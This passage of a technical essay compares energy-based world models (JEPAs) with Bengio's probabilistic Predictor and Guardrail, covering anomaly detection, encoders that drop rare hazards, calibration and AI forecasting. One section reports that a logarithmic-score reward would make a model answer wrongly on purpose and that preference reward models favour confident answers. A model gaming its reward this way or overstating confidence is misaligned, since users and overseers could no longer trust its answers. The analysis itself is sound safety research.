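Their explanation involves how much the images vary. Suppose familiar images have 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Relative to the most likely image, in which every value is 0, a typical familiar image has a log-density of about −1,536. Now take unfamiliar images whose values have a standard deviation of only 0.5. Their log-density is about −384, so the model gives them a far higher density. It would still practically never produce one, because there are so many more images like the familiar ones.

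One response is to refuse inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. In the example, familiar images nearly always have a log-density within about 120 of −1,536, so this test would easily catch the unfamiliar ones.

### How density depends on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that neither test can work in general, because densities depend on how one chooses to describe the data. Suppose a robot handles cubic boxes with sides between 1 and 3 decimetres, and all lengths in this range are equally common. We could also describe each box by its volume or by how many such boxes fit in a row one metre long:

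| Description | Density of the smallest box | Density of the largest box |
|---|---|---|
| Side length | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Volume | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Boxes per metre | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A robot that refuses low-density boxes would refuse the largest ones if it described boxes by volume, and the smallest ones if it described them by how many fit in a metre. If it used side length, every box would have the same density. The three descriptions contain the same information, and each density is exactly right.

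Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, there is always a description in which every familiar input has the same density, so testing for unusually high or low densities doesn't help there either. They also show how to construct a description that gives each point almost any chosen density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through cases where a change of coordinates makes detection fail. Pixels are one possible description of a scene, so there is no special reason to treat low density in pixels as a sign that an input is unfamiliar.

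The argument also applies to JEM's energy, which represents a density, but not to the probabilities of events. If there is a 50% chance that a cubic box has sides longer than 2 decimetres, there is also a 50% chance that its volume is above 8 cubic decimetres. This favours Bengio's yes-or-no questions over densities.

Comparing two densities also avoids the problem, since a change of description multiplies both by the same factor. If π is the share of inputs that are familiar, Bayes' rule gives:

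P(familiar|x) = π p_in(x) / (π p_in(x) + (1 − π) p_out(x))

The abstention rule needs this probability. But someone has to specify p_out, the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and nobody knows in advance what those inputs will look like. Le Lan and Dinh similarly conclude that detecting anomalies requires explicit assumptions about what counts as one.

### Energy-based transformers

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* makes a broader claim about energies and uncertainty. Its models assign an energy to a context x together with a possible prediction ŷ. They start from a random prediction and improve it by following the slope of the energy:

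ŷ ← ŷ − α∇E(x, ŷ)

Here α is the step size, and the slope is with respect to ŷ. Training compares the final prediction with the right answer. According to the paper, the energy shows how uncertain the model is, including for video, where ordinary transformers have no simple way to express uncertainty.

The evidence consists mainly of individual cases. In two example sentences, easy words such as "the" and "but" had lower energies than harder ones such as "fox" and "problem". In a video, the energy was high while the scene was mostly empty, fell when a blue garment appeared and rose again when it was removed. These patterns are suggestive, but they don't show how often predictions with a given energy are wrong, as calibration would require.

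Such comparisons may not always work. If we add the same number to every energy in a context, the slope, the final prediction and the training loss don't change. As with a classifier's logits, training therefore doesn't determine whether "fox" in one context should have a higher energy than "the" in another.

Comparing several predictions for the same context doesn't have this problem, because the added number cancels. The researchers had their models generate several predictions and keep the one with the lowest energy. The resulting improvement grew from 4–8% to 10–14% during training. This supports LeCun's view that energies are good for ranking answers, but it doesn't show that they measure uncertainty.

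The largest models had 800 million parameters. The paper reports difficulty with data that have many separate modes, probably because training favours an energy surface with a single valley. For the car that may turn left or right, such a surface could again give the lowest energy to a future halfway between the two, which never happens.

### Unfamiliar, uncertain and dangerous

An input is unfamiliar if it differs from the training data, uncertain if the available evidence leaves several outcomes plausible, and dangerous if acting on it could cause serious harm. These properties can occur separately:

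| Situation | Unfamiliar | Uncertain | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup with a new pattern away from the edge | Yes | No | No |
| Predicting a coin toss | No | Yes | No |
| Swinging the arm at a bystander, as in many recorded accidents | No | No | Yes |
| Running the arm with the gate open for the first time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An input's energy can at best indicate whether the input is unfamiliar. A robot that refused every unfamiliar input would refuse to move a new cup but would still swing its arm at a bystander in a familiar scene. To prevent that swing, the robot must predict harm, and to decide whether a small risk is acceptable, it needs the probability of that harm.

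A Bayesian predictor's response to an unfamiliar input would depend on whether its theories make different predictions about it. The speed and gate theories make the same prediction for a factory with a repainted floor, so the forecast there would stay the same. Their predictions differ for the open gate, so the forecast rises to 20%. But a predictor that lacks the gate theory may confidently predict no risk, and the "no prediction" output included in its design would help only if something else triggered it.

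An energy detector could provide that trigger without any model of why the gate matters. It would only have to flag an open gate as something absent from the training data. But the gate may take up only a small part of the camera image, while a repainted floor changes most of it. The detector could then stop the robot because of the paint and let it run with the gate open.

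## What prediction in an abstract representation can hide

A JEPA's prediction may also omit the open gate, because its encoder may have left the gate out. A JEPA predicts its own encoding of the future, so training can reduce the prediction error either by improving the predictor or by making the encoder discard whatever is hard to predict.

### Invisible ice

Suppose 2% of roads have a patch of ice that no camera can see. A car that takes a bend at normal speed slides if there is ice and holds the road otherwise. Let one component of the encoding be 1 if the car slides and 0 if it doesn't. Both futures look the same in advance, so the predictor has to give one number for both, and under squared error the best number is the average, 0.02. Another encoder leaves this component out:

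| Encoder | Prediction | Energy of a slide | Energy of no slide | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the slide | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 |
| Drops the slide | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first encoder's prediction is the probability of a slide, and its average error is the expected Brier score of that forecast. The second encoder makes no errors in training, but it gives sliding and holding the road the same encoding. A planner that uses it therefore has no basis for slowing down before the bend, and a guardrail that reads its encodings wouldn't detect a slide even while it was happening.

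Turning the second encoder's energies into probabilities wouldn't help, because the resulting forecasts could be perfectly calibrated about everything the encoding contains and still provide no information about ice.

### The same spread everywhere

Even if the encoder keeps an uncertain feature, a plain JEPA doesn't show how uncertain its prediction is. Suppose the encodings s have d components and follow a Gaussian around the prediction ŝ, with the same variance σ² in every component and every situation. Then:

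−ln p(s|x) = ‖s − ŝ‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) ln(2πσ²)

The second term is constant, so for a given encoder, minimizing the squared error is the same as maximizing this likelihood. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) sets out the same equivalence. In the Gibbs formula, β is 1/(2σ²) and Z is (2πσ²)^(d/2). We can therefore read a plain JEPA as a normalized model of its encodings whose Z is easy to compute, but whose spread is the same in every situation.

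Suppose a car's stopping point varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres on dry roads and 5 metres on roads in poor condition, and both kinds of road are equally common. If a model uses a single standard deviation σ for both, the best value is about 3.6 metres. For a pedestrian standing 10 metres beyond the expected stopping point, the model then predicts a 0.24% chance that the car reaches them on either kind of road. The true chance is practically zero on dry roads and 2.3% on roads in poor condition, where the model understates the risk about tenfold.

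The predictor could also output a variance σ²(x) for each situation. For each component, the loss would then be:

(s − ŝ)² / (2σ(x)²) + ln σ(x)

With a fixed encoder, this loss is lowest when σ(x) matches the actual spread. If the encoder trains on the loss too, it can lower the loss without limit by shrinking all the encodings, so the system still needs protection against collapse. The variance also covers only what the encoder keeps, so for the encoder that dropped the slide, the correct variance is zero.

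### What fills the encoding instead

VICReg and the Gaussian target of Balestriero and LeCun force every component of the encoding to vary, but neither specifies what the components should record.

Rescaled to the required standard deviation of 1, the slide component equals 7 when the car slides and −0.14 when it doesn't. Nothing predicts it, so its average squared error equals its variance, 1. A component for the colour of the car's bonnet differs between cars but stays the same throughout a drive, so its error is zero. The regularizer prevents an empty encoding, but training can satisfy it by encoding the bonnet's colour instead of whether the car slides.

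*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), which LeCun co-wrote, showed this problem with videos of a moving dot. The researchers added background noise that either changed in every frame or stayed fixed within each video. After training JEPAs on a million sequences, they tried to read the dot's position from the encodings with a single linear layer. This worked when the noise changed but failed when it was fixed. A model trained to reconstruct the images, by contrast, did well unless the noise was very bright.

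The paper explains the failure by showing that an encoder can copy the fixed noise and bring every term of the VICReg loss to zero. The noise is easy to predict, varies enough between videos and has uncorrelated components. The researchers suggest that a JEPA trained on dashcam footage might similarly encode the clouds instead of the traffic.

*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that this argument shows that such an encoder reaches zero loss, but not that the objective favors it over others. It aims to prove the stronger claim without assuming Gaussian noise. Contrastive training doesn't solve the problem either, since *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) found the same failure in two contrastive architectures and traced it to the training objective.

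These experiments show that encoders can favor useless features that are easy to predict. The experiment closest to the ice example is in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026), where a visual cue always determined the reward. The cue ranged from a fresh coin toss at every step to a constant. A JEPA encoded the cue only as it became predictable, while a model trained by reconstruction encoded it throughout. Since the cue was equally relevant in every case, its predictability determined whether the JEPA encoded it.

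### Features that help predict other features

An unpredictable feature can still be worth keeping if it helps predict something else. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) give the example of a traffic light whose next colour may be unpredictable, but whose current colour helps predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop. They prove that, among the sets of features that suit the encoding's capacity, an ideally trained encoder keeps one whose current values carry the most information about that set's next values.

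To test this, they trained JEPAs on collages of two images and a two-coloured light. At each step, one image was replaced. With probability q, the light's colour determined which one; otherwise the choice was random. The light's next colour was always a coin toss. As q increased, a classifier could read the light's colour from the encoding more accurately, even though the light never became more predictable.

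This makes the encoder somewhat less likely to drop the ice. Once a car starts to slide, the slide helps predict where the car will end up, so if the encoder keeps the car's position, keeping the slide too can improve its predictions. But an event that happens 2% of the time carries at most 0.14 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for the light. Keeping it therefore can't improve or worsen the objective by much, and the objective doesn't measure how bad a slide would be.

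Unrelated parts of the scene can also affect whether the encoder keeps a feature. In another experiment, Levy and colleagues made one pair of images better at predicting each other. The encoder then represented that pair better and a second pair worse, although the second pair had not changed. Adding a sensor with very predictable readings to a car could similarly make the encoder drop the slide. The encodings in these experiments had only three components, so it is unclear how large these effects would be in a big model trained on real video.

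### Irrelevant to what?

LeCun would reply that encoders are supposed to discard some information. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), he and his colleagues say that a JEPA's encodings keep predictable information and discard low-level features.

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for this. It bounds how far a planner that uses a JEPA falls short of the best plan. A larger encoding loses less information but takes more data to learn. Predicting raw observations is the extreme case, with no loss of information and the largest error from limited data. In the paper's experiments, predicting encodings was also more robust when observations were unpredictable. But the theory measures success by the chance of reaching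 a goal, which doesn't count harm along the way. The bound for plans of several steps also assumes that every action has exactly one possible outcome in a given state, so it doesn't cover the ice example.

*Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) discusses another result in LeCun's favour, that a JEPA with Gaussian regularization can recover the variables that generated its observations. The guarantee holds when those variables are Gaussian, but the presence or absence of ice isn't a Gaussian variable. The paper argues that the regularizer should have a different target for variables such as the joint angles of a robot arm.

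The problem with LeCun's reply is that relevance depends on the decision. The position of each leaf doesn't help a driver anticipate other cars, but wet leaves on the road affect braking. A JEPA usually learns its encoding before anyone has specified a decision, so it has to use predictability as a substitute for relevance. This often works because most of the unpredictable detail in a video is useless, but rare accidents with invisible causes are both unpredictable and relevant.

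An encoding can also keep the relevant features but weight them wrongly. *D-JEPA* (2026) reports a case in which a failed plan had a smaller predicted distance to the goal than a successful one.

Developers can add a training target to make the encoder keep particular information. *H-JEPA* uses a term that trains the encoder so that the agent's action can be predicted from the encodings before and after it. This favours features that the agent affects, but a driver doesn't affect whether there is ice. In the reward experiment, a similar term didn't preserve the cue when the actions were random, because they carried no information about it. A more direct solution is to train the encoder to predict whether the car will slide, but someone has to think of sliding in advance. The new target is also a yes-or-no question of the kind Bengio proposes.

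### Surprise at impossible events

The strongest evidence that JEPAs keep important features comes from tests of physical understanding. Garrido and colleagues borrowed a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos that differ in one respect, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen reappears or vanishes. The model predicted the encodings of upcoming frames from earlier frames. They measured surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual encodings, and classified the video with more surprise as the impossible one.

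V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, and in 66% and 62% on two others. Guessing would give 50%. Two multimodal language models of the time and a model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks. Even a V-JEPA trained on one week of video did better than chance. For V-JEPA's prediction error to rise when a ball vanishes, its encodings must contain something about the ball, so training didn't discard everything of interest.

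A smaller version of V-JEPA did much better than untrained networks on tests of whether objects continue to exist when hidden. On one benchmark, it did not do significantly better than they did on collisions, on whether solid objects can pass through each other, or on whether objects keep their colour. Garrido and colleagues attribute this mainly to the low frame rate. A robot that moves its arm near people would especially need to predict collisions.

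Choosing between two nearly identical videos is also easier than judging one, because any surprise that both videos share cancels out. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) found that V-JEPA models' surprise followed very similar patterns in the possible and impossible videos, so small fluctuations could decide which had the higher average. High accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't give us a cutoff for flagging a single video. A slide on ice is also physically possible, so it needn't produce high surprise even in a model that has learned physics very well.

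### Reading density from the encoder

JEPA-SCORE, which Randall Balestriero and colleagues introduced in 2025, estimates how common an input is from the encoder alone. Park and Um (2026), in *Beyond Generative Priors*, give the formula:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ ln σ_i(J(x))

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the encoding with respect to the input. Its nonzero singular values, σ_i, measure how much the encoder stretches small changes to the input in different directions.

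Stretching can reveal density. Suppose 90% of inputs lie evenly within the first metre of a ten-metre range and 10% lie evenly within the other nine. An encoder that spreads its outputs evenly between 0 and 1 has to map the first metre to an interval of length 0.9 and the other nine to an interval of length 0.1. Its slope is then 0.9 in the first part and 0.011 in the second, which equals the density of inputs per metre in each part. An encoder for images compresses many pixels into fewer numbers and usually aims for a Gaussian distribution instead of an even one, so its JEPA-SCORE is only a proxy for density. Park and Um cite earlier work that found the score to correlate with density.

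They applied JEPA-SCORE to CIFAR-10 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million images. Of the 25 images with the lowest scores, 60% were birds and 24% were planes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. They then used the score to steer a diffusion model towards rare images. J(x) is too large for computing the exact score to be practical here, so they approximated the score with about ten singular values. *LeCellModel* (2026) uses JEPA-SCORE as a density proxy for gene activity in single cells.

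JEPA-SCORE supports LeCun's view that a model can learn about a distribution without computing Z, but it doesn't solve the ice problem, because it measures how common an input is, not how likely a slide is to follow. It also can't detect what the encoder ignores. If a change to the input leaves the encoding the same, the corresponding singular value is zero and drops out of the sum. Adding a rare feature that the encoder ignores therefore wouldn't change an image's score. The score also depends on how one describes the data, as densities do in general.

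### Predicting several encodings

Huang's VJEPA (the V stands for "variational", not "video") predicts a distribution over future encodings instead of a single one. Sampling from it gives a range of plausible futures. Huang reports that in a small simulated system, VJEPA ignored noisy distractions that ruined the representations of models trained to reconstruct their observations. Ignoring such noise is usually desirable, but invisible ice is just as unpredictable, so the model could ignore it too.

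A Gaussian distribution would also describe the slide badly. With the correct mean of 0.02 and standard deviation of 0.14, it would assign a probability of about 0.03% to values above 0.5, although slides happen 2% of the time. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) proposes mixtures of several Gaussians, which can give separate outcomes their own probabilities.

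In *Branch-JEPA*, Song, Xing and colleagues (2026) use a predictor that outputs six possible encodings, each with a weight, and a decoder that turns each encoding into a path. They trained the model with the energy score, a proper scoring rule, and tested it on Argoverse 2, a collection of traffic recordings. From five seconds of movement and a map, the model predicts where a road user will go over the next six seconds.

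To check the probabilities, they sorted the end of each path into one of four manoeuvres (stop, straight, left or right) and added up the weights for each. The baseline was a JEPA of the same size with a single branch, which therefore always gives one manoeuvre a probability of 100%. These are averages over five training runs, tested on 24,988 scenes:

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
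| One branch | 0.121 | 0.060 |
| Mixture of Gaussians, trained by likelihood | 0.101 | 0.026 |
| Six branches, training only the closest | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Six branches, equal weights | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| Six branches, learned weights | 0.092 | 0.016 |

The drop in calibration error from 0.060 to 0.016 is not impressive by itself, because the baseline could have matched it without any new information. The baseline always gave one manoeuvre a probability of 100%. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all four manoeuvres, so each wrong prediction scores 2, and the baseline's average of 0.121 means that it was wrong in 6% of scenes. This is also its calibration error. If it had given its chosen manoeuvre 94% every time and split the rest evenly among the others, its calibration error would have been close to zero, but its Brier score would have fallen only to about 0.116. Branch-JEPA's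 lower score of 0.092 therefore shows that it learned something about which scenes are uncertain and what else might happen in them.

Much of this improvement probably doesn't come from predicting encodings. When the researchers removed the encoding part of the training loss, the Brier score on a separate set of scenes rose only from 0.093 to 0.095, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss also compares the decoded paths with the road user's actual path, a target the researchers chose, so the encoder can't freely discard information about that path.

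The results also provide little evidence about rare dangers. The version with six equal weights can only express probabilities in steps of one sixth, yet it scored almost as well as the version with learned weights. The calibration error only covers the manoeuvre to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model could therefore do well on both measures without giving any branch to an outcome with a probability of 2%.

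### What statements leave out

Bengio's Predictor has a similar limitation, because it only reports beliefs that someone can express as true-or-false statements. An experienced driver may slow down because a road looks wrong, without being able to say why. A neural network could learn the same cue from video, but Bengio and colleagues train the Predictor on statements, and whoever turns the video into statements may leave the cue out.

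In principle, statements can describe anything a camera records, down to "pixel 4,017 is darker than pixel 4,018", but that much detail brings back the problem of modelling whole images. The Guardrail would also miss a slide into a ditch if people had defined harm only as hitting a person.

The Predictor is scored on a fixed set of questions, while a JEPA learns which features of the outcome to predict. If the training data record whether cars slid, the Predictor can't lower its penalty by leaving out slides. Its lowest possible average penalty on that question under the Brier score is 0.0196, which it gets by assigning a slide a 2% probability. A JEPA incurs the same penalty if it keeps the slide as a 0-or-1 component of its representation, but it can avoid the penalty by dropping the slide.

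Omissions are also easier to find in a list of statements than in an encoding, because people can read the statements. Checking whether an encoding contains something usually requires training a classifier to detect it. In both cases, someone must first think to check for ice. They could then ask the Predictor a new question, but a JEPA that had dropped the slide would need a new encoder.

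## Whether probabilistic training produces calibrated predictions

Training a Predictor with a penalty that depends on whether cars slide pushes it to estimate that risk, but its estimate can still be wrong in two ways. Training may not bring the estimate all the way to the posterior, and the posterior may not match how often cars slide. Suppose a predictor gives a pump a 0.5% chance of failing during a shift, the exact posterior is 1%, and the pump actually fails on 3% of shifts. More computing power would narrow only the gap between 0.5% and 1%.

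### How an exact posterior can be wrong

Suppose we consider only two theories, that a pump fails on 1% of shifts and that it fails on 10%, and we start with equal probabilities. After 1,000 shifts with 30 failures, Bayes' rule favours the 1% theory by about 14 billion to one. The forecast for the next shift is therefore about 1%, a third of the true frequency of 3%, even though the calculation is correct. Another 1,000 shifts would raise the posterior probability of the 1% theory without improving the forecast.

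A poor prior usually does less lasting damage. If we had included the 3% theory with a prior of one in a million, its probability would reach that of the 1% theory after about 1,000 shifts and then exceed it. But this only works if the data can distinguish between the theories, and the records of the factory with the closed gate can't.

Bengio and colleagues state both epistemic caution and their safety theorem relative to the posterior, so an answer of 1% for the pump would count as correct. They describe this as turning the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment into an optimization problem. This simplifies the safety proof, but someone standing next to the pump cares about the 3%.

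### Overconfident classifiers

Most image classifiers are trained to minimize the logarithmic score, which is a proper score, yet *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that newer classifiers were less calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer errors. The paper linked this to larger networks and changes in training methods, but left the reason open. One likely reason is that a large network can classify every training image correctly. It can then keep lowering its score on those images by pushing its probabilities towards 100%, although it will still get some new images wrong.

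The same paper found that the simplest remedy, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. This method divides all the logits by a number T, chosen to minimize the penalty on held-out examples. If a classifier's logits for two classes are 4 and 0, the first class has a probability of 98%. With T = 2, this falls to 88%. Since logits are negative energies, choosing T is the same as choosing the inverse temperature β = 1/T for an energy-based model.

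A temperature that suits familiar data may not suit other data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that most classifiers were slightly overconfident on familiar data and tended to become more overconfident as the data moved away from the training distribution. Even after temperature scaling, every model's calibration error grew under such shifts.

### Bayesian networks and cold posteriors

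A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. Such networks are the closest existing test of Bengio's advice to average over theories. The main alternative is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random starting point.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) argues that ensembles should do better when none of the candidate models is true, because they combine models. For the pump, weighting the 1% theory by 7/9 and the 10% theory by 2/9 gives exactly 3%. Bayes' rule would never settle on those weights, because it shifts weight toward the single theory that fits best. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods on shifted data. Recalibration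 after training fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well.

These methods only approximate the posterior, so their failures could come from the approximation. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) therefore sampled the posterior carefully, and found that it predicted systematically worse than a single network trained the ordinary way. Raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with T well below 1, improved predictions. With T = 0.1, this "cold posterior" treats every training example as if it had occurred ten times. The paper questions the value of more accurate approximations if the posterior itself is poor.

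Later experiments suggest that the cold posterior effect comes mostly from the model's assumptions. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found no such effect when the researchers turned off data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of each image. On film reviews, the ordinary posterior beat both a single network and an ensemble of 50. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that each of these three factors could produce the effect on its own. Curation matters because curators often leave out images with disputed labels, so the remaining labels are less noisy than the model assumes.

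So the cold posterior is better evidence of wrong assumptions than of a flaw in Bayes' rule. This is only partly reassuring for Bengio's system, which would learn from a huge collection of records that people chose to write and keep. The design by Bengio and colleagues includes variables for how each record was selected, but the Predictor would have to learn that selection process correctly. In the 2021 study of posteriors, the Bayesian networks also generalized surprisingly poorly when the data shifted, even though their posteriors were more accurate.

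### What language models learn from the logarithmic score

Language models provide some evidence that probabilistic training can produce calibrated predictions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. For each question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, though they had been trained only to predict text.

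One explanation for calibration is that a miscalibrated model could easily improve its predictions. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average logarithmic loss from 0.696 to 0.673, so training should find this change if it is easy to learn. It is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. The model can't tell this when it has to reason its way to a result, and base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were miscalibrated. They were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up too small a share of the samples.

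Further training often undoes this calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model and a version of it trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version trained on people's preferences between answers, an objective that isn't a proper score. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in such preference training give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that rewarding models for correct mathematical answers worsened their existing overconfidence.

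### Adding a proper score to reinforcement learning

A reward that depends only on correctness gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q along with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best report is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that probability as its confidence.

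The logarithmic score wouldn't work here, although it is also strictly proper. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would have a reward of 0. The model would get a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

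They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions whose answers require combining several paragraphs, some of which were missing. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
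| Correctness reward plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the calibration error equaled the share of wrong answers in both settings, as it would if the model's stated confidence were always 100%. Adding the Brier term fixed this on similar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, the stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

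The base model's error of 0.53 doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured how often the model gave each answer. Damani and colleagues instead asked the model to write its confidence as a number. Predicting text trains a model to write the numbers people would write, which may not match the model's own error rate. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the model's distribution over meanings instead of using stated numbers.

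More recent studies agree that the reward matters but disagree on how well this kind of training works. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), three small models were most overconfident under a correctness reward and less so under Brier-type rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing methods that train accuracy and confidence together noticeably reduce performance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training may fail to calibrate a model even when the reward favors calibration. A model that starts out stating high confidence almost every time rarely produces low values, so training has little chance to reinforce them. Supervised training on a wider range of confidence values beforehand improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

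### Forecasts of real events

Questions about the future are closer to what Bengio's Predictor would have to answer. The usual standard is superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and in late 2025 they were still much better than language models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 prediction-market questions, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. It puts superforecasters at 0.15 to 0.20 on similar questions, with a calibration error of only 0.03 to 0.05.

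The gap has since narrowed or closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

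The claim of parity has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with later forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this for measuring newer models against a fixed set of old human predictions. Many of the benchmark's questions also come with a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse on these questions than the price they had been given, and that none beat it after he corrected for the number of tests. Ding and Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four leading models to forecast all 104 matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

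A guardrail also needs forecasts of what would happen if the system acted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that it is unclear how good they are now. Success at predicting elections and football matches is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can predict what would happen with the gate open.

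### How many forecasts it takes to check a small risk

Average Brier scores are also a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half of the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rare events but does moderately well on the other questions gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10.

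The effect is more extreme for smaller risks. If a forecaster gives 0.1% to events that happen 1% of the time, the error adds 0.00008 to her expected Brier score on those questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that GPT-4.5, the best language model at the time, scored 0.02 worse than superforecasters, a difference about 250 times as large.

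We can instead count how often such events happen. Suppose a forecaster has assigned a probability of 0.1% to each of many independent events, and we want to know whether the true rate is 0.1% or 1%. If none of 300 events happens, we can rule out 1% with 95% confidence. But if 0.1% is right, at least one of the 300 will still happen 26% of the time, so we would often reject a calibrated forecaster. To keep both kinds of error below 5%, we need about 630 forecasts, and should reject the forecaster if three or more of the events happen. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% with the same limits on error takes about 15,700 forecasts.

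These counts include only forecasts of 0.1%. If only one question in 20 gets a probability that low, the first test needs about 12,600 questions to yield 630 such forecasts, far more than the 300 in the prediction-market study. The events must also be independent, so 630 forecasts about the same financial crisis would not be enough. If the events were catastrophes, nobody could wait for the outcomes.

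Forecasting tournaments may encourage systems that can't express small risks. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, 38% of the prize-winning bots in one tournament set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts, and those that did tended to score better. This is probably because one confident mistake can wipe out a season's gains. But a bot that never forecasts below 1% can't show whether a risk is an acceptable one in a million or an unacceptable one in a thousand.

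### Auditing probabilities and energies

A defender of probabilities could reply that even badly calibrated forecasts can be checked and corrected. If events given a 10% chance happen 20% of the time, we can read future 10% forecasts as 20%. The Metaculus review found that Platt scaling, which fits such a correction to past forecasts, improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016.

We can treat energies in the same way, provided that the model gives an energy to "harm" and another to "no harm". Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

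p(harm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × (E_no harm − E_harm))))

The input can be an energy difference or the log-odds of a stated probability. Either way, the result is a probability that we can compare with new outcomes. So stating probabilities from the start has no great advantage if there is a record of outcomes.

Both corrections can also be inaccurate for small risks. With a = 0 and b = 1, an energy gap of 6.9 between harm and no harm corresponds to a risk of 0.1%. If b is really 0.7, the risk is 0.8%. Past cases with risks between 10% and 90% may not determine b precisely enough to show which value is right, and the relationship between energy gap and risk may change for smaller risks. A forecast of 0.1% from a probabilistic model has the same problem.

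The two approaches differ more when there are no outcomes to learn from. Before anyone has opened the factory's gate, nobody can fit a and b for an open gate, and an energy alone doesn't give the probability of injury. A forecast of 20% does, though nobody can yet compare it with a frequency. If the forecast comes from Bengio's system, an engineer can also see which theories it rests on. Here it would rest on the gate theory, which has a probability of 50% and predicts injury with a probability of 40%. The engineer could dispute either number, or test the open gate with a dummy before a worker walks through it.
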